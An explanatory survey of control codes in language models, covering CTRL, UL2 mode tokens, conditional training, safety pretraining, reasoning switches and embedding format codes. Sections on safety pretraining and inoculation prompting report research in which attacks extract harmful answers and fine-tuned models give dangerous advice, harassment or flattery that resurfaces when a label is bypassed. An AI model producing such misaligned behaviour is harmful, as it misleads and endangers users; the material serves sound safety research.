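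One measure was regard, a classifier's score for how favorably a text portrays the person in it. Another was the ratio of texts with mostly male words to texts with mostly female words among texts about professions, averaged over groups of professions.

| Text | Negative regard, African Americans | Negative regard, European Americans | Male texts per female text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 25.0% | 25.1% | 2.94 |
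| CTRL, Opinion code | 34.1% | 33.2% | 1.85 |
| CTRL, Thoughts code | 32.0% | 31.8% | 2.15 |
| Original Wikipedia articles | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.29 |

Changing the code from Wikipedia to Opinion raised the share of unfavorable portrayals by 8 to 9 percentage points, even though every opening came from Wikipedia. The two racial groups differed by less than one point under each code. The two Reddit codes also produced more texts with strong sentiment, both positive and negative. Toxic texts were rare under all three codes.

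None of the three codes was the least biased on every measure. The Wikipedia code produced the most favorable portrayals, but its texts were also the most male-dominated, even more so than Wikipedia's own articles. In science and technology, it produced eight male-leaning texts for every female-leaning one, compared with fewer than five under the other two codes. Only about 7 percent of texts on professions leaned toward either gender, so these ratios come from a small part of the output.

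A user of CTRL can't ask for the frankness of r/changemyview without its unfavorable portrayals, because one code stands for both. Krause and colleagues add that codes for sources are of little use for specifying what a model should not write, such as insults. Later developers instead trained codes on labels for quality or safety.

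## What do the mode tokens in UL2 do?

The mode tokens [R], [S] and [X] stand for the training exercises in which Tay and colleagues had UL2 restore hidden parts of a text. Someone who later uses the model for another task, such as summarizing a news story, can put one of these tokens before the prompt. The token is meant to make the model work the way it learned to in the matching exercise.

### Seven ways to hide text

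Researchers call this kind of exercise denoising. The original text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label the data. *Birdie* (Blouir, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two forms with the sentence "Bird songs fill the early morning air". In infilling, also called span corruption, the model might receive "Bird (gap) the early (gap)" and must write "songs fill" and "morning air". In prefix language modeling, it receives "Bird songs fill" and must write the rest.

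Before UL2, most developers picked one training objective per model. T5, trained on infilling, was good at tasks such as classification after fine-tuning, but poor at writing freely or learning a task from examples in the prompt. The best-known models for those purposes, such as GPT-3, were trained to predict the next token. Tay and colleagues wanted one model that could do both kinds of task, so they mixed the objectives.

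The UL2 paper describes each training exercise with three numbers: the mean length of a hidden span (μ), the share of the text hidden, or corruption rate (r), and the number of spans (n). In a text of L tokens, r × L are hidden, so n is about r × L / μ. Next-token prediction is the special case where one span covers the whole text (μ = L, r = 1, n = 1). If the model may see the first P tokens, the single span has length L − P and r is 1 − P/L.

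UL2 mixes seven settings. For a text of 512 tokens, they work out as follows:

| Token | Mean span | Rate | Hidden tokens | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [R] | 3 | 15% | 77 | 26 |
| [R] | 8 | 15% | 77 | 10 |
| [S] | 128 | 25% | 128 | 1, at the end |
| [X] | 3 | 50% | 256 | 85 |
| [X] | 8 | 50% | 256 | 32 |
| [X] | 64 | 15% | 77 | 1 |
| [X] | 64 | 50% | 256 | 4 |

[R] stands for regular denoising, which is T5's objective. The gaps are short and have text on both sides, so the task resembles filling in facts. [S] stands for sequential denoising, which hides only the end of the text, on average the last quarter, so the model sees no text after the gap. [X] stands for extreme denoising, which covers any setting with long spans or a high corruption rate. It varies the most of the three, since an example can have 85 small gaps or a single large one. The seven settings occur about equally often,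 so roughly four in seven training examples begin with [X] and only one in seven with [S].

During training, the mode token adds little to what the model can already see. In the [R] and [X] exercises, a marker replaces each missing span, while an [S] input just stops. The number and spacing of the markers are almost enough to tell [R] from [X]. With 26 gaps, about 17 visible tokens separate one gap from the next, but with 85 gaps, only 3 do. This redundancy makes it hard to predict how the model will respond when the token and the markers don't match.

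### Choosing a mode for a task

Tay and colleagues call the use of these tokens after pretraining "mode switching". A developer picks whichever of the three tokens stands for the pretraining exercise they consider most similar to the task, then puts it at the start of every input, both during fine-tuning and afterwards. If the developer only prompts the model and leaves its weights alone, they just add the token to the prompt. Mode tokens differ from T5's prefixes, which name the task itself, and from the switches in some later models, which turn step-by-step reasoning on or off.

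The 20-billion-parameter model that Google released has more descriptive names for the tokens. [R] becomes [NLU] (natural language understanding), [X] becomes [NLG] (natural language generation), and [S] becomes [S2S] (sequence to sequence).

These names are a poor guide to which token works best. Tay and colleagues tested the 20-billion-parameter model, without any worked examples, on SuperGLUE's eight language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. [S2S] was the best token for six tasks and [NLU] for only two. They name the best token for each task but don't give the other tokens' scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

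### A test on two benchmarks

The UL2 paper contains one direct comparison of the mode tokens. It tested an encoder-decoder trained on 7 billion tokens of text, far fewer than the trillion used for the 20-billion-parameter model. The tests were SuperGLUE and XSum, a benchmark of one-sentence summaries of news articles, with one worked example in the prompt. Rouge-1 and Rouge-L score a summary from 0 to 100 for its overlap with a human-written one. Rouge-1 is based on the number of shared words, and Rouge-L on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

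| Model and token | XSum, Rouge-1 | XSum, Rouge-L | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 33.9 |
| UL2, no token | 13.2 | 10.8 | 38.3 |
| UL2, [R] | 13.5 | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| UL2, [S] | 11.6 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| UL2, [X] | 8.9 | 7.6 | 38.7 |

On XSum, the choice of token matters mainly because a wrong one hurts performance. Compared with using no token, [X] lowered Rouge-1 by a third and [S] by 12 percent, while [R] raised it by only 2 percent.

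Tay and colleagues write that using the right or wrong token can make a 48 percent difference on XSum. That figure matches the gap between the scores with no token (13.2) and with [X] (8.9). The gap between the best and worst tokens is 52 percent, so a user could avoid nearly all of the loss by leaving the token out.

Even the 2 percent gain is doubtful. It is a difference of 0.3 points between two single scores, with no margin of error. It may also overstate the token's benefit, because UL2 was always trained with a mode token.

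On SuperGLUE, all three tokens scored slightly higher than no token, but all four scores were within 0.4 points of each other. The mode may not matter for such tasks, or the model may have learned too little for any token to make a difference. In a separate experiment with more training, a UL2 model with 335 million parameters scored 41.3 on SuperGLUE from one example and 73.1 after fine-tuning.

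On XSum, [R] did best and [X] did worst, which is not what the tokens' descriptions suggest. Tay and colleagues designed the [X] exercises to imitate writing a long passage from limited information, and they expected [R] to help a model acquire knowledge rather than learn to write fluently. Summarizing is a writing task, so [X] looks like the natural choice. [S] would also be a reasonable guess, because a summary follows the article much as a continuation follows an opening. One possible reason [R] did best is that a one-sentence summary is short compared with the article, like the short spans the model fills in under [R].

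UL2 was trained only on web text, so the two benchmarks also tested it on held-out tasks. For such a task, a developer can't tell from the description which mode is best and has to try all three, as well as prompting without a token.

### The mixture matters more than the tokens

Most of UL2's advantage over T5 comes from mixing pretraining tasks rather than from the mode tokens. On XSum, UL2 without a token had almost twice T5's Rouge-1 score, and adding [R] raised it by 0.3 points. Even with [X], the worst token, UL2 scored higher than T5. On SuperGLUE, UL2 without a token scored 4.4 points higher than T5, and the best token added another 0.4.

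This comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. Tay and colleagues suspected that the tokens also help during training by letting the model tell the exercises apart. If so, some of the benefit would remain in the weights even when a user leaves the token out. Testing this would require a second model trained on the same mixture without tokens, which the UL2 paper doesn't include.

The paper does compare UL2 with single objectives, using encoder-decoder models with 335 million parameters and 32 billion tokens of text:

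| Objective | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE, one example | XSum Rouge-L, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix language modeling | 69.3 | 38.2 | 6.5 |
| Span corruption (T5) | 72.0 | 38.5 | 7.5 |
| UL2 | 73.1 | 41.3 | 11.5 |

UL2 beat T5 on all nine measures in this experiment. Its lead on the four benchmarks was 0.4 to 2.6 percent after fine-tuning and 7 to 363 percent with one example in the prompt. The 363 percent lead was on a dialogue benchmark where both models did badly, with T5 scoring 1.4 and UL2 scoring 6.6. In a later run with about a billion parameters, T5 beat UL2 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, by 84.7 to 83.3.

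Tay and colleagues also varied the mixture, and this changed the one-example XSum score much more than [R] did. Adding spans with a mean length of 32 to a mixture whose longest mean was 12 raised the Rouge-L score from 4.1 to 10.6. Removing the [S] exercise from a mixture with spans of 3, 8 and 64 lowered it from 11.5 to 7.3. Raising the share of [S] to half left the XSum score about the same, at 11.8, but lowered the SuperGLUE score from 41.3 to 38.1.

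Training on long gaps thus made the model better at summarizing, even though using the token for long gaps made it worse. The model can evidently use what it learns from an exercise without that exercise's token. In CTRL, by contrast, a code and the texts it was trained with influenced the output in the same direction.

### U-PaLM and mode prompts

In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) applied the mixture to PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters that had already finished training on next-token prediction alone. They trained the largest version on another 1.3 billion tokens, which took five days and added 0.16 percent to the computation used to train it. They reduced the seven settings to three, with half of the examples for [S2S] and a quarter each for [NLU] and [NLG].

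The new model, U-PaLM, beat PaLM on 21 of 26 standard language tasks. This doesn't show that the tokens helped, because the extra training also changed the attention pattern so that the model could read its prompt in both directions, and the mixture of training objectives may have contributed too.

The U-PaLM paper illustrates the tokens' effects with examples instead of scores. In one, the prompt is an English question to be answered in Vietnamese. PaLM answered correctly but not in Vietnamese. Without a mode token, U-PaLM answered "xanh", which can mean green or blue. It gave the correct, specific Vietnamese word only with [S2S]. The researchers suggest that a token can give access to knowledge the model acquired in one mode but not in another.

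A single question is little evidence for that. With [NLU] and [NLG], the researchers also put a gap marker at the end of the prompt, as in training, so the marker may have contributed to the differences. Only the difference between [S2S] and no token is due to the mode token alone.

In another example, the prompt was a request for a haiku about a cat baking a cake on a lake. The model always chose the most probable next token, so a fixed prompt would have produced the same poem every time. Each combination of mode token, with or without the gap marker, produced a different poem. This use is modest but practical, because someone who only wants variety doesn't need to know which token is best.

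The extra training also taught the model to fill gaps, such as a missing step in the middle of a list of instructions. PaLM had not been trained on gap markers and ignored them. Filling a gap requires the marker, which shows where the text is missing, but does not require a mode token.

### Flan-UL2 and the cost of a token

Flan-UL2, the next version of the 20-billion-parameter model, no longer needed mode tokens. It is UL2 with further training on Flan, a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. In the post announcing it, *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, Tay (2023) calls the tokens "rather mandatory to get good performance" but "a little cumbersome", because users often had to change their code for fine-tuning or prompting. His team therefore trained UL2 for another 100,000 steps without mode tokens, so that it would forget them, before training it on Flan.

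Tay's description of the mode tokens as "rather mandatory" is hard to reconcile with a 2 percent gain on XSum. The published test used a model with much less training, and the tokens may have mattered more in the large model. Tay may also have had other tasks in mind. The UL2 paper reports no test of the large model without the tokens.

Tay and colleagues removed the mode tokens mostly for convenience. The Flan tasks had none, and the researchers admit that adding them would have been the better solution but that they were too lazy to do it. Removing the tokens took 100,000 training steps, a twentieth of the 2 million in UL2's original training, although with smaller batches.

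Flan-UL2 remained competitive without the mode tokens it had been trained with. Its average over four benchmark settings was 49.1, compared with 47.6 for Flan-T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, and 49.9 for a Flan version of PaLM with 62 billion. The team didn't train a version that kept the tokens, and it lengthened the model's input during the same 100,000 steps, so the scores don't isolate the effect of removing them. An instruction such as "Summarize this article" already identifies the task, so a mode token probably adds little.

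Users of FLAN-UL2 no longer need to add a mode token to a request. The sample prompt on Hugging Face's *FLAN-UL2* documentation page just asks for a step-by-step recipe for bolognese pasta.

### Later models that use the mixture

Later developers adopted UL2's mixture more readily than its tokens. Blouir and colleagues used the mixture as a baseline for training state space models, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to each one. They describe UL2 simply as a fixed mixture of infilling and prefix language modeling. Their short examples of these two objectives have no mode token in front, though they may have omitted it for simplicity.

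The Birdie training method adds tasks such as copying a text and putting shuffled words back in order, and it automatically adjusts the proportion of each task during training. In a test that required finding up to 32 phone numbers in a long directory, Birdie clearly improved a state space model's performance, while training on the UL2 mixture did not give the model the ability to do the task. How well a mixture works may therefore depend on the kind of model.

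Google's T5Gemma models show how far the two parts of UL2 have separated. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) turned text generators from the Gemma 2 family into encoder-decoders, training one set with UL2 and another with prefix language modeling. After fine-tuning, the UL2 encoders usually scored higher on SuperGLUE, for example 85.4 against 84.4 in a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The prefix-trained models were generally better at generating text, but they had the extra advantage of learning from a stronger model's predictions (distillation).

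Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) chose UL2 for the next generation of T5Gemma, described in *T5Gemma 2*. They used five settings. The mean spans were 3, 12 and 32 tokens, except in the sequential exercise, where the mean span was three quarters of the text instead of one quarter. With a 1-billion-parameter encoder and a decoder of the same size, UL2 averaged 39.8, compared with 38.8 for prefix language modeling with distillation.

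Neither T5Gemma paper mentions mode tokens. The first says that its UL2 data follows the original recipe, so the training texts may have contained them, but users don't seem to need them. Google DeepMind's *T5Gemma model card*, for a version trained with UL2, gives two sample inputs without a token, "Once upon a time," and a request for a poem about machine learning. Even if the training data did contain the tokens, UL2 scored only 0.3 points lower without a token than with the best one in the original XSum test.

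## Can codes separate harmful text or switch reasoning on and off?

Because CTRL's domain codes name sources, a user who wants one feature of a source gets all its other features too. Conditional training instead ties the code to the property that matters, such as whether a text is offensive. A classifier scores each piece of training text, and the developers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it based on the score. The model learns to predict both kinds of text. Later, when someone uses the model, the software supplies the "good" token to get good text.

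A model without these tokens has to infer from the text so far whether it is continuing good or bad text, so an abusive opening tends to lead to more abuse. Prepending the good token should prevent this however the text begins. Training on the bad sentences still updates the shared weights, so the model can learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from them.

### Good and bad tokens

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three goals were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as names and email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. Software scored the training texts sentence by sentence, or line by line for code. Labeling such small pieces worked substantially better than using coarser labels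 like CTRL's.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared conditional training with ordinary training and four alternatives. Filtering discards documents with poor scores. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of each token in a bad sentence. The other two methods come from reinforcement learning and give better-scoring text more weight in the loss.

Texts from the ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for texts from the conditionally trained model. To check for lost ability, Korbak and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3. Across three tasks, conditional training was the only alternative to ordinary training that never lost to another alternative on both behavior and ability in the same task. Filtering came close on good behavior and produced even tidier Python, but it reduced ability more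 than any other method in two of the three tasks. Programming was the exception to conditional training's good record, because filtering did better on a test of whether the code works.

The tokens helped most when training included them from the start. The model's texts scored 0.0013 for personal information with tokens throughout training, and 0.0018 with tokens only in the second half. Automated attacks made every model behave worse, and the scores were still rising after ten rounds. Even then, conditional training remained up to ten times better than ordinary training on toxicity and personal information.

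Two details of the method address problems with earlier codes. About 1 percent of the training sentences had no token, to give the model some practice without one. For toxicity and personal information, the software also stopped the model from writing either token. Otherwise the model could have labeled its next sentence as bad and then followed that label, much as CTRL could write a new star rating in the middle of a text.

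### Keeping harmful text or deleting it

Korbak and colleagues argue that deleting bad text instead of labeling it wastes useful data, and that less varied data can make a model less robust and more biased. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested deletion on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the models a little further on school mathematics, since even harmless training can undo earlier safety training, and then measured how often attacks got harmful answers out of them.

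| Training data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts on moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags in harmful text | about 8% |

On its own, deleting harmful text made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text if its training data contains none. The model's average score on nine benchmarks barely changed, from 42.8 percent before deletion to 42.7 percent after, so this experiment supports keeping harmful text for safety rather than for ability.

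The harmfulness tag in the last row is related to control codes, but the model predicts it instead of reading it in the prompt. Maini and colleagues inserted the tag at random in unsafe passages, at 5 percent of positions, and never in safe text. When the model generates text, it develops several candidate continuations at once, and after each step the software checks how probable the tag would be as the next token. A high probability serves as a warning, so the software discards the half of the candidates where the tag is most probable and continues with the most likely of the rest.

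When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, about 30 percent of attacks succeeded. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when used from the start. But Maini and colleagues' fine-tuned model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten texts and refusals, so the timing of the tags may explain only part of the gap.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) offers another argument for labeling. It marks sentences containing hazardous knowledge with a token, then trains the model to refuse hazardous questions by default but predict the answers when the token is present. Models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge refused more selectively. The method is not designed to protect a model when an attacker has its weights.

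However, labeling harmful text does not by itself stop a model from producing it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) trained models on insecure code with a warning not to use it. These models produced such code about as often as models trained on it without the warning, and every output included the warning. They had learned to produce the warning and the code together. Korbak and colleagues avoided this by prompting with the good token and blocking the model from generating the bad one.

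### Behavior that escapes its label

Labeling bad behavior in training is useful only if the model doesn't produce that behavior when the label is absent. Researchers have tested this mostly with inoculation prompting. Developers train a model on bad examples under a prompt that asks for the bad behavior, then leave the prompt out when people use the model. Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6.

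In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained this way rarely showed the unwanted behavior by default, but prompts similar to the original one easily brought it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that prompts with the opposite meaning, or with only a few words in common with the original, could also bring it back. Including written reasoning in the training examples helped, reducing DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers under the original prompt from 18.4 to 3.1 percent.

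Unlike an English prompt, a newly invented token does not share words and meanings with many other prompts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, therefore gave a 120-billion-parameter model a new token to mark a context where misbehavior is allowed. They first trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly in that context but behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice about money, health and sports, with the token in the prompt.

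| Model and prompt in use | Dangerous advice | Other misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No explanatory documents, neutral prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Explanatory documents, neutral prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Explanatory documents, prompt with a related English word | 51% | 37% |

The token more than halved both rates, but a related English word, which had no effect before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, undid nearly all of the benefit. One likely reason is that the training prompts were English sentences containing the token. The surrounding words predicted bad advice just as well as the token did, so the model did not have to rely on the token alone.

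How well the method worked also depended on the model's size. It did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters, and at 550 billion it clearly reduced only the other misbehavior. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary inoculation prompting worked better against dangerous advice and about equally well against the rest.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used the token alone as the system prompt. They first trained only the token's vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. They then fine-tuned the model on bad examples with the token and clean examples without it, and finally removed the token from the vocabulary so that no user could enter it.

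They compared this with a version of inoculation prompting that also includes clean examples. Where the comparison was informative, an English description of the bad trait brought back misaligned answers in 12 to 32 percent of cases with inoculation prompting and in at most 8 percent with the token. The largest drop, from 32 to 0.1 percent, was on sports advice in a Qwen model. The token's learned meaning mattered, because a token that kept the vectors of the word "thing" was easier to bypass.

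The method failed to contain harassment and flattery of the user's mistakes, and one of the three models lost part of a harmless habit it was supposed to keep. An attacker with access to the weights could restore part of the contained behavior in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides the behavior rather than deleting it.

### Web addresses as codes

Developers can also use codes to make a model learn faster, even if they don't plan to steer it later. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name of each web page, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. They removed the domain names for the last 10 percent of training.

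| Training | Average on ten tasks, no address in use |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 |
| Addresses on 90% of texts, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90%, then none | 56.7 |

The second row shows why the final phase is necessary. A model that had always trained with an address lost more than five points without one. This loss quantifies the problem with testing a model such as CTRL or UL2 without its code.

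With the final phase, the model matched an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens while using a third fewer tokens. But the gain is only one point, and about half of it comes from a single task. Scores fell slightly on three of the ten tasks, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. More convincingly, they also found gains with other training data and with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

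The names themselves don't seem to matter for learning. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7. The addresses apparently helped by marking which texts belong together.

The addresses still worked as control codes after the final phase. On commonsense questions asked without worked examples, the model scored 54.7 percent with no address, 60.9 percent with a trivia site's address, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses, one for each task, raised the model's average across ten tasks by 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 points for a model trained without addresses.

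Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used artificial languages to find a hidden drawback of training with codes. They generated sentences in five steps, choosing between two sets of rules at each step, which gives 32 possible grammars. Codes in front of half the training sentences named the choices for none, one, three or all five of the steps, and the other half had placeholders. The models then had to complete sentences without any codes. The table gives the share of completed sentences that were grammatical.

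| Choices named in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| One | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| All five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With a five-token prompt, the model trained on full codes never completed a sentence correctly, while the model without codes usually did. With longer prompts, partial codes gave a modest advantage and full codes gave almost none.

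Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting prediction into two steps, as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example. The model has to work out the grammar from the prompt, then continue the sentence in that grammar. Codes make the second step easier to learn because they indicate which grammar produced each training sentence. But they also give the model less practice at working out the grammar from the text. When Higuchi and colleagues tried to identify the grammar from the internal vectors of models trained with three or five codes, they did no better than chance with a five-token prompt. A longer prompt contains enough clues to make up for the missing practice.

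The problem arose even though half of the training sentences had no codes. Developers wouldn't have noticed it from the loss, which was practically identical for all four models. Gao and colleagues' main benchmarks used prompts with five worked examples, which made them long enough to fall on the favorable side of this trade-off. It is less clear whether their final phase also protects performance on very short prompts.

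### A switch for reasoning

Many recent models can either answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning, and some let the user choose with a control code. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built such a switch. They trained a model to reason, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. Examples with reasoning had /think in the user or system message, though some had no flag because reasoning is the default. Examples without reasoning had /no_think.

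The model writes its reasoning in a separate block before the answer, and in the /no_think examples this block is empty. Developers can therefore also turn reasoning off by starting the reply with an empty block, so the model goes straight to the answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the largest models learned the two modes from such examples, and the smaller ones learned them by imitating the larger ones.

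Switching reasoning on makes replies longer, which can greatly reduce accuracy when the token limit is low. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on grade-school math problems. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model was about equally accurate in both modes, but used an average of 744 tokens with reasoning and 153 without. With a limit of 256, it solved 87.5 percent of the problems without reasoning and 18.0 percent with it, because almost every reply with reasoning hit the limit.

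Longer reasoning helps on harder tasks. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested the newer Qwen-3.8-Flash on a cooperative bomb-defusal task. The success rate was 20.4 percent with reasoning off, 30.6 percent with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7 percent with no cap.

### How completely the switch works

An empty reasoning block doesn't stop a model from reasoning in its answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this leakage in Qwen3-8B by counting words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which are typical of a model reconsidering its work. For comparison, they used the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no reasoning mode. MATH500 and AIME24 are sets of competition math problems.

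| Model and mode | MATH500: accuracy | Tokens | Such words | AIME24: accuracy | Tokens | Such words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 82.9% | 958 | 646 | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |

Turning reasoning off removed about 99 percent of these words, but the answers were still longer than the older model's. Wang and colleagues also used another language model to check the outputs of three Qwen3 models for reasoning. With the switch off, it detected reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of the visible answers.

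That figure probably overstates the failure. The judge counted any step-by-step working in the answer, and the one math prompt that Wang and colleagues print in full asks the model to reason step by step. A user who turns reasoning off to get shorter replies may be happy with a worked solution of 958 tokens instead of 4,384.

A cleaner test is to train the same base model in different ways. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on direct answers alone and another on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning. On MATH500, the direct-only model wrote 430 tokens per answer and used none of the telltale words. The mixed model, with reasoning off, wrote 2,971 tokens per answer and used those words 64,622 times in total. It also solved 77.4 percent of the problems, against 53.1 percent for the direct-only model, so the leaked reasoning evidently helped. On AIME24, the mixed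 model leaked much less reasoning. It wrote 854 tokens per answer, against 583 for the direct-only model, and used a single telltale word.

Some ways of training reduced the leakage. Direct answers became shorter when there was more training data, when direct answers made up a larger share of it, and when the two kinds of answer came from different questions. With 20,000 examples, a model that learned reasoning first and had direct answers mixed in afterwards gave direct answers of 870 tokens on MATH500, compared with 2,214 for a model trained on both from the start. Wang and colleagues suspect that learning to reason and learning when to reason interfere with each other, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

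They combined 140,000 examples with the two-stage order and compared the result with a standard mixture of 80,000. On MATH500, direct answers shrank from 1,086 to 586 tokens and the number of telltale words fell from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63 percent. But on science and math questions from the MMLU benchmark, accuracy with reasoning off dropped from 81.0 to 60.6 percent as the answers became half as long, which contradicts their claim that the recipe maintains accuracy.

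*Path-Lock Expert* (2026), by several of the same researchers, changes the network instead of the data. It gives each layer two feed-forward networks, one per mode, and the control token selects which one processes the text. The direct answers became shorter and more accurate, and performance with reasoning stayed the same. The two modes still share the attention layers, so they are not entirely separate models.

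The code can also affect answers when the model does no reasoning. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested models on questions about images and video with the reasoning setting on but the reasoning block left empty, so the models had to answer at once. Qwen3.8-27B and several models from the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma families were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate this way than with the setting off. Since the models wrote no reasoning in either case, the loss must come from the prompt. The models probably saw few training examples in which the setting was on but no reasoning followed.

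## How do format codes give one document several embeddings?

Researchers can use embeddings of paper abstracts to sort the papers into fields, estimate how often they will be cited, or find the ones most similar to a given paper. Singh and colleagues suspected that one embedding per paper could not serve all these uses well. They assembled SciRepEval, a benchmark of 24 tasks, and used it to train and test models that produce a different embedding for each kind of use.

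Earlier encoders for scientific papers learned from citations alone. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues, in *SPECTER*, trained a model to place each paper near the papers it cites. Singh (2023), in *SPECTER2*, argues that such training helps find similar papers but may not give the best results for classification, regression (predicting a number) or search. SPECTER's benchmark was unlikely to reveal such a weakness because four of its seven tasks measured similarity, and models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others.

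### Why one space may not suit every use

A linear classifier or regressor multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so a weight of zero removes a number's effect. A search for similar papers often uses the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and every number counts toward that distance.

Suppose an encoder gives four papers these embeddings of two numbers, x and y:

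| Paper | Subject | Year | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Protein folding | 2005 | −1 | 0 |
| B | Protein folding | 2020 | −1 | 5 |
| C | Databases | 2005 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Databases | 2020 | 1 | 5 |

A classifier that assigns papers with a negative x to biology and the rest to computing gets all four right. A regressor that multiplies y by 3 and adds 2005 gets every year right. But A is 5 away from B and only 2 away from C, so a search for papers similar to A returns a paper on databases first.

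Dividing y by ten fixes the search, because B is then only 0.5 away from A. The regressor can still recover the year by multiplying y by 30 instead of 3, so a single space would work for all three uses if the numbers were exact. But real embeddings are noisy, and with the larger multiplier, the same error in y changes the predicted year by ten times as much.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Cain applied an invertible linear transformation to the network's internal vectors and adjusted the final layer to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but on average roughly two of each image's ten nearest neighbors changed. The average overlap between the old and new lists was 0.72, counting shared images as a fraction of all images on either list.

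Some uses of embeddings conflict more directly. *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE* (Romero, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Who was Isaac Newton?" and "Who was the father of Calculus?" A similarity task should place these questions close together because they refer to the same person, but a search task should place them far apart because neither answers the other. If the questions are among the texts being searched, no single distance between them suits both tasks.

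Comparisons between models also suggest that a model that does well at one use may not do well at another. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) ranked 22 models on several tasks. The rankings had correlations above 0.91 between different retrieval tests and above 0.81 between different classification tests, where 1 means the same order. Correlations between retrieval and classification rankings were lower.

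Singh and colleagues grouped tasks by format. Predicting a paper's year and predicting its citation count both use the embedding to predict a number, so both get the regression code. If every task had a separate embedding, storage would grow with the number of tasks, and a new task would have no embedding of its own.

### From an abstract to an embedding

The model produces an embedding in four steps:

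1. Software joins the paper's title and abstract, with a separator token between them.
2. It puts [CLF] in front for classification, [RGN] for regression or [PRX] for proximity. A search query gets [QRY].
3. The encoder processes the code and the text together through all its layers.
4. The software takes the final layer's vector at the code's position, a list of 768 numbers, as the embedding.

SPECTER also joins the title and abstract, but it reads the embedding at [CLS], a token that is the same for every paper and use. With format codes, both the token where the embedding is read and that token's attention weights depend on the use.

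The starting values of the codes' vectors made little difference to the results. The codes' names don't affect the model's output either. Ai2, the research institute that developed SciRepEval, publicly released the model with format codes as *scirepeval_ctrl*. The release's file history suggests that the developers renamed the proximity code from SAL to PRX without changing the weights.

### A loss for each format

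Singh and colleagues took encoders already trained on citations, trained them further on eight of the benchmark's tasks, and held out the other 16.

| Format | Code | Training tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | [CLF] | Fields of study, medical subject headings | Cross-entropy |
| Regression | [RGN] | Citation count, year of publication | Squared error |
| Proximity | [PRX] | Citations, highly influential citations, papers by the same author | Triplet margin |
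| Search | [QRY] for queries, [PRX] for papers | Matching short queries to papers | Triplet margin |

For classification and regression, each task has its own small linear layer, called a head, that turns the embedding into a prediction. The head for fields of study, for example, has an output for each of 23 fields.

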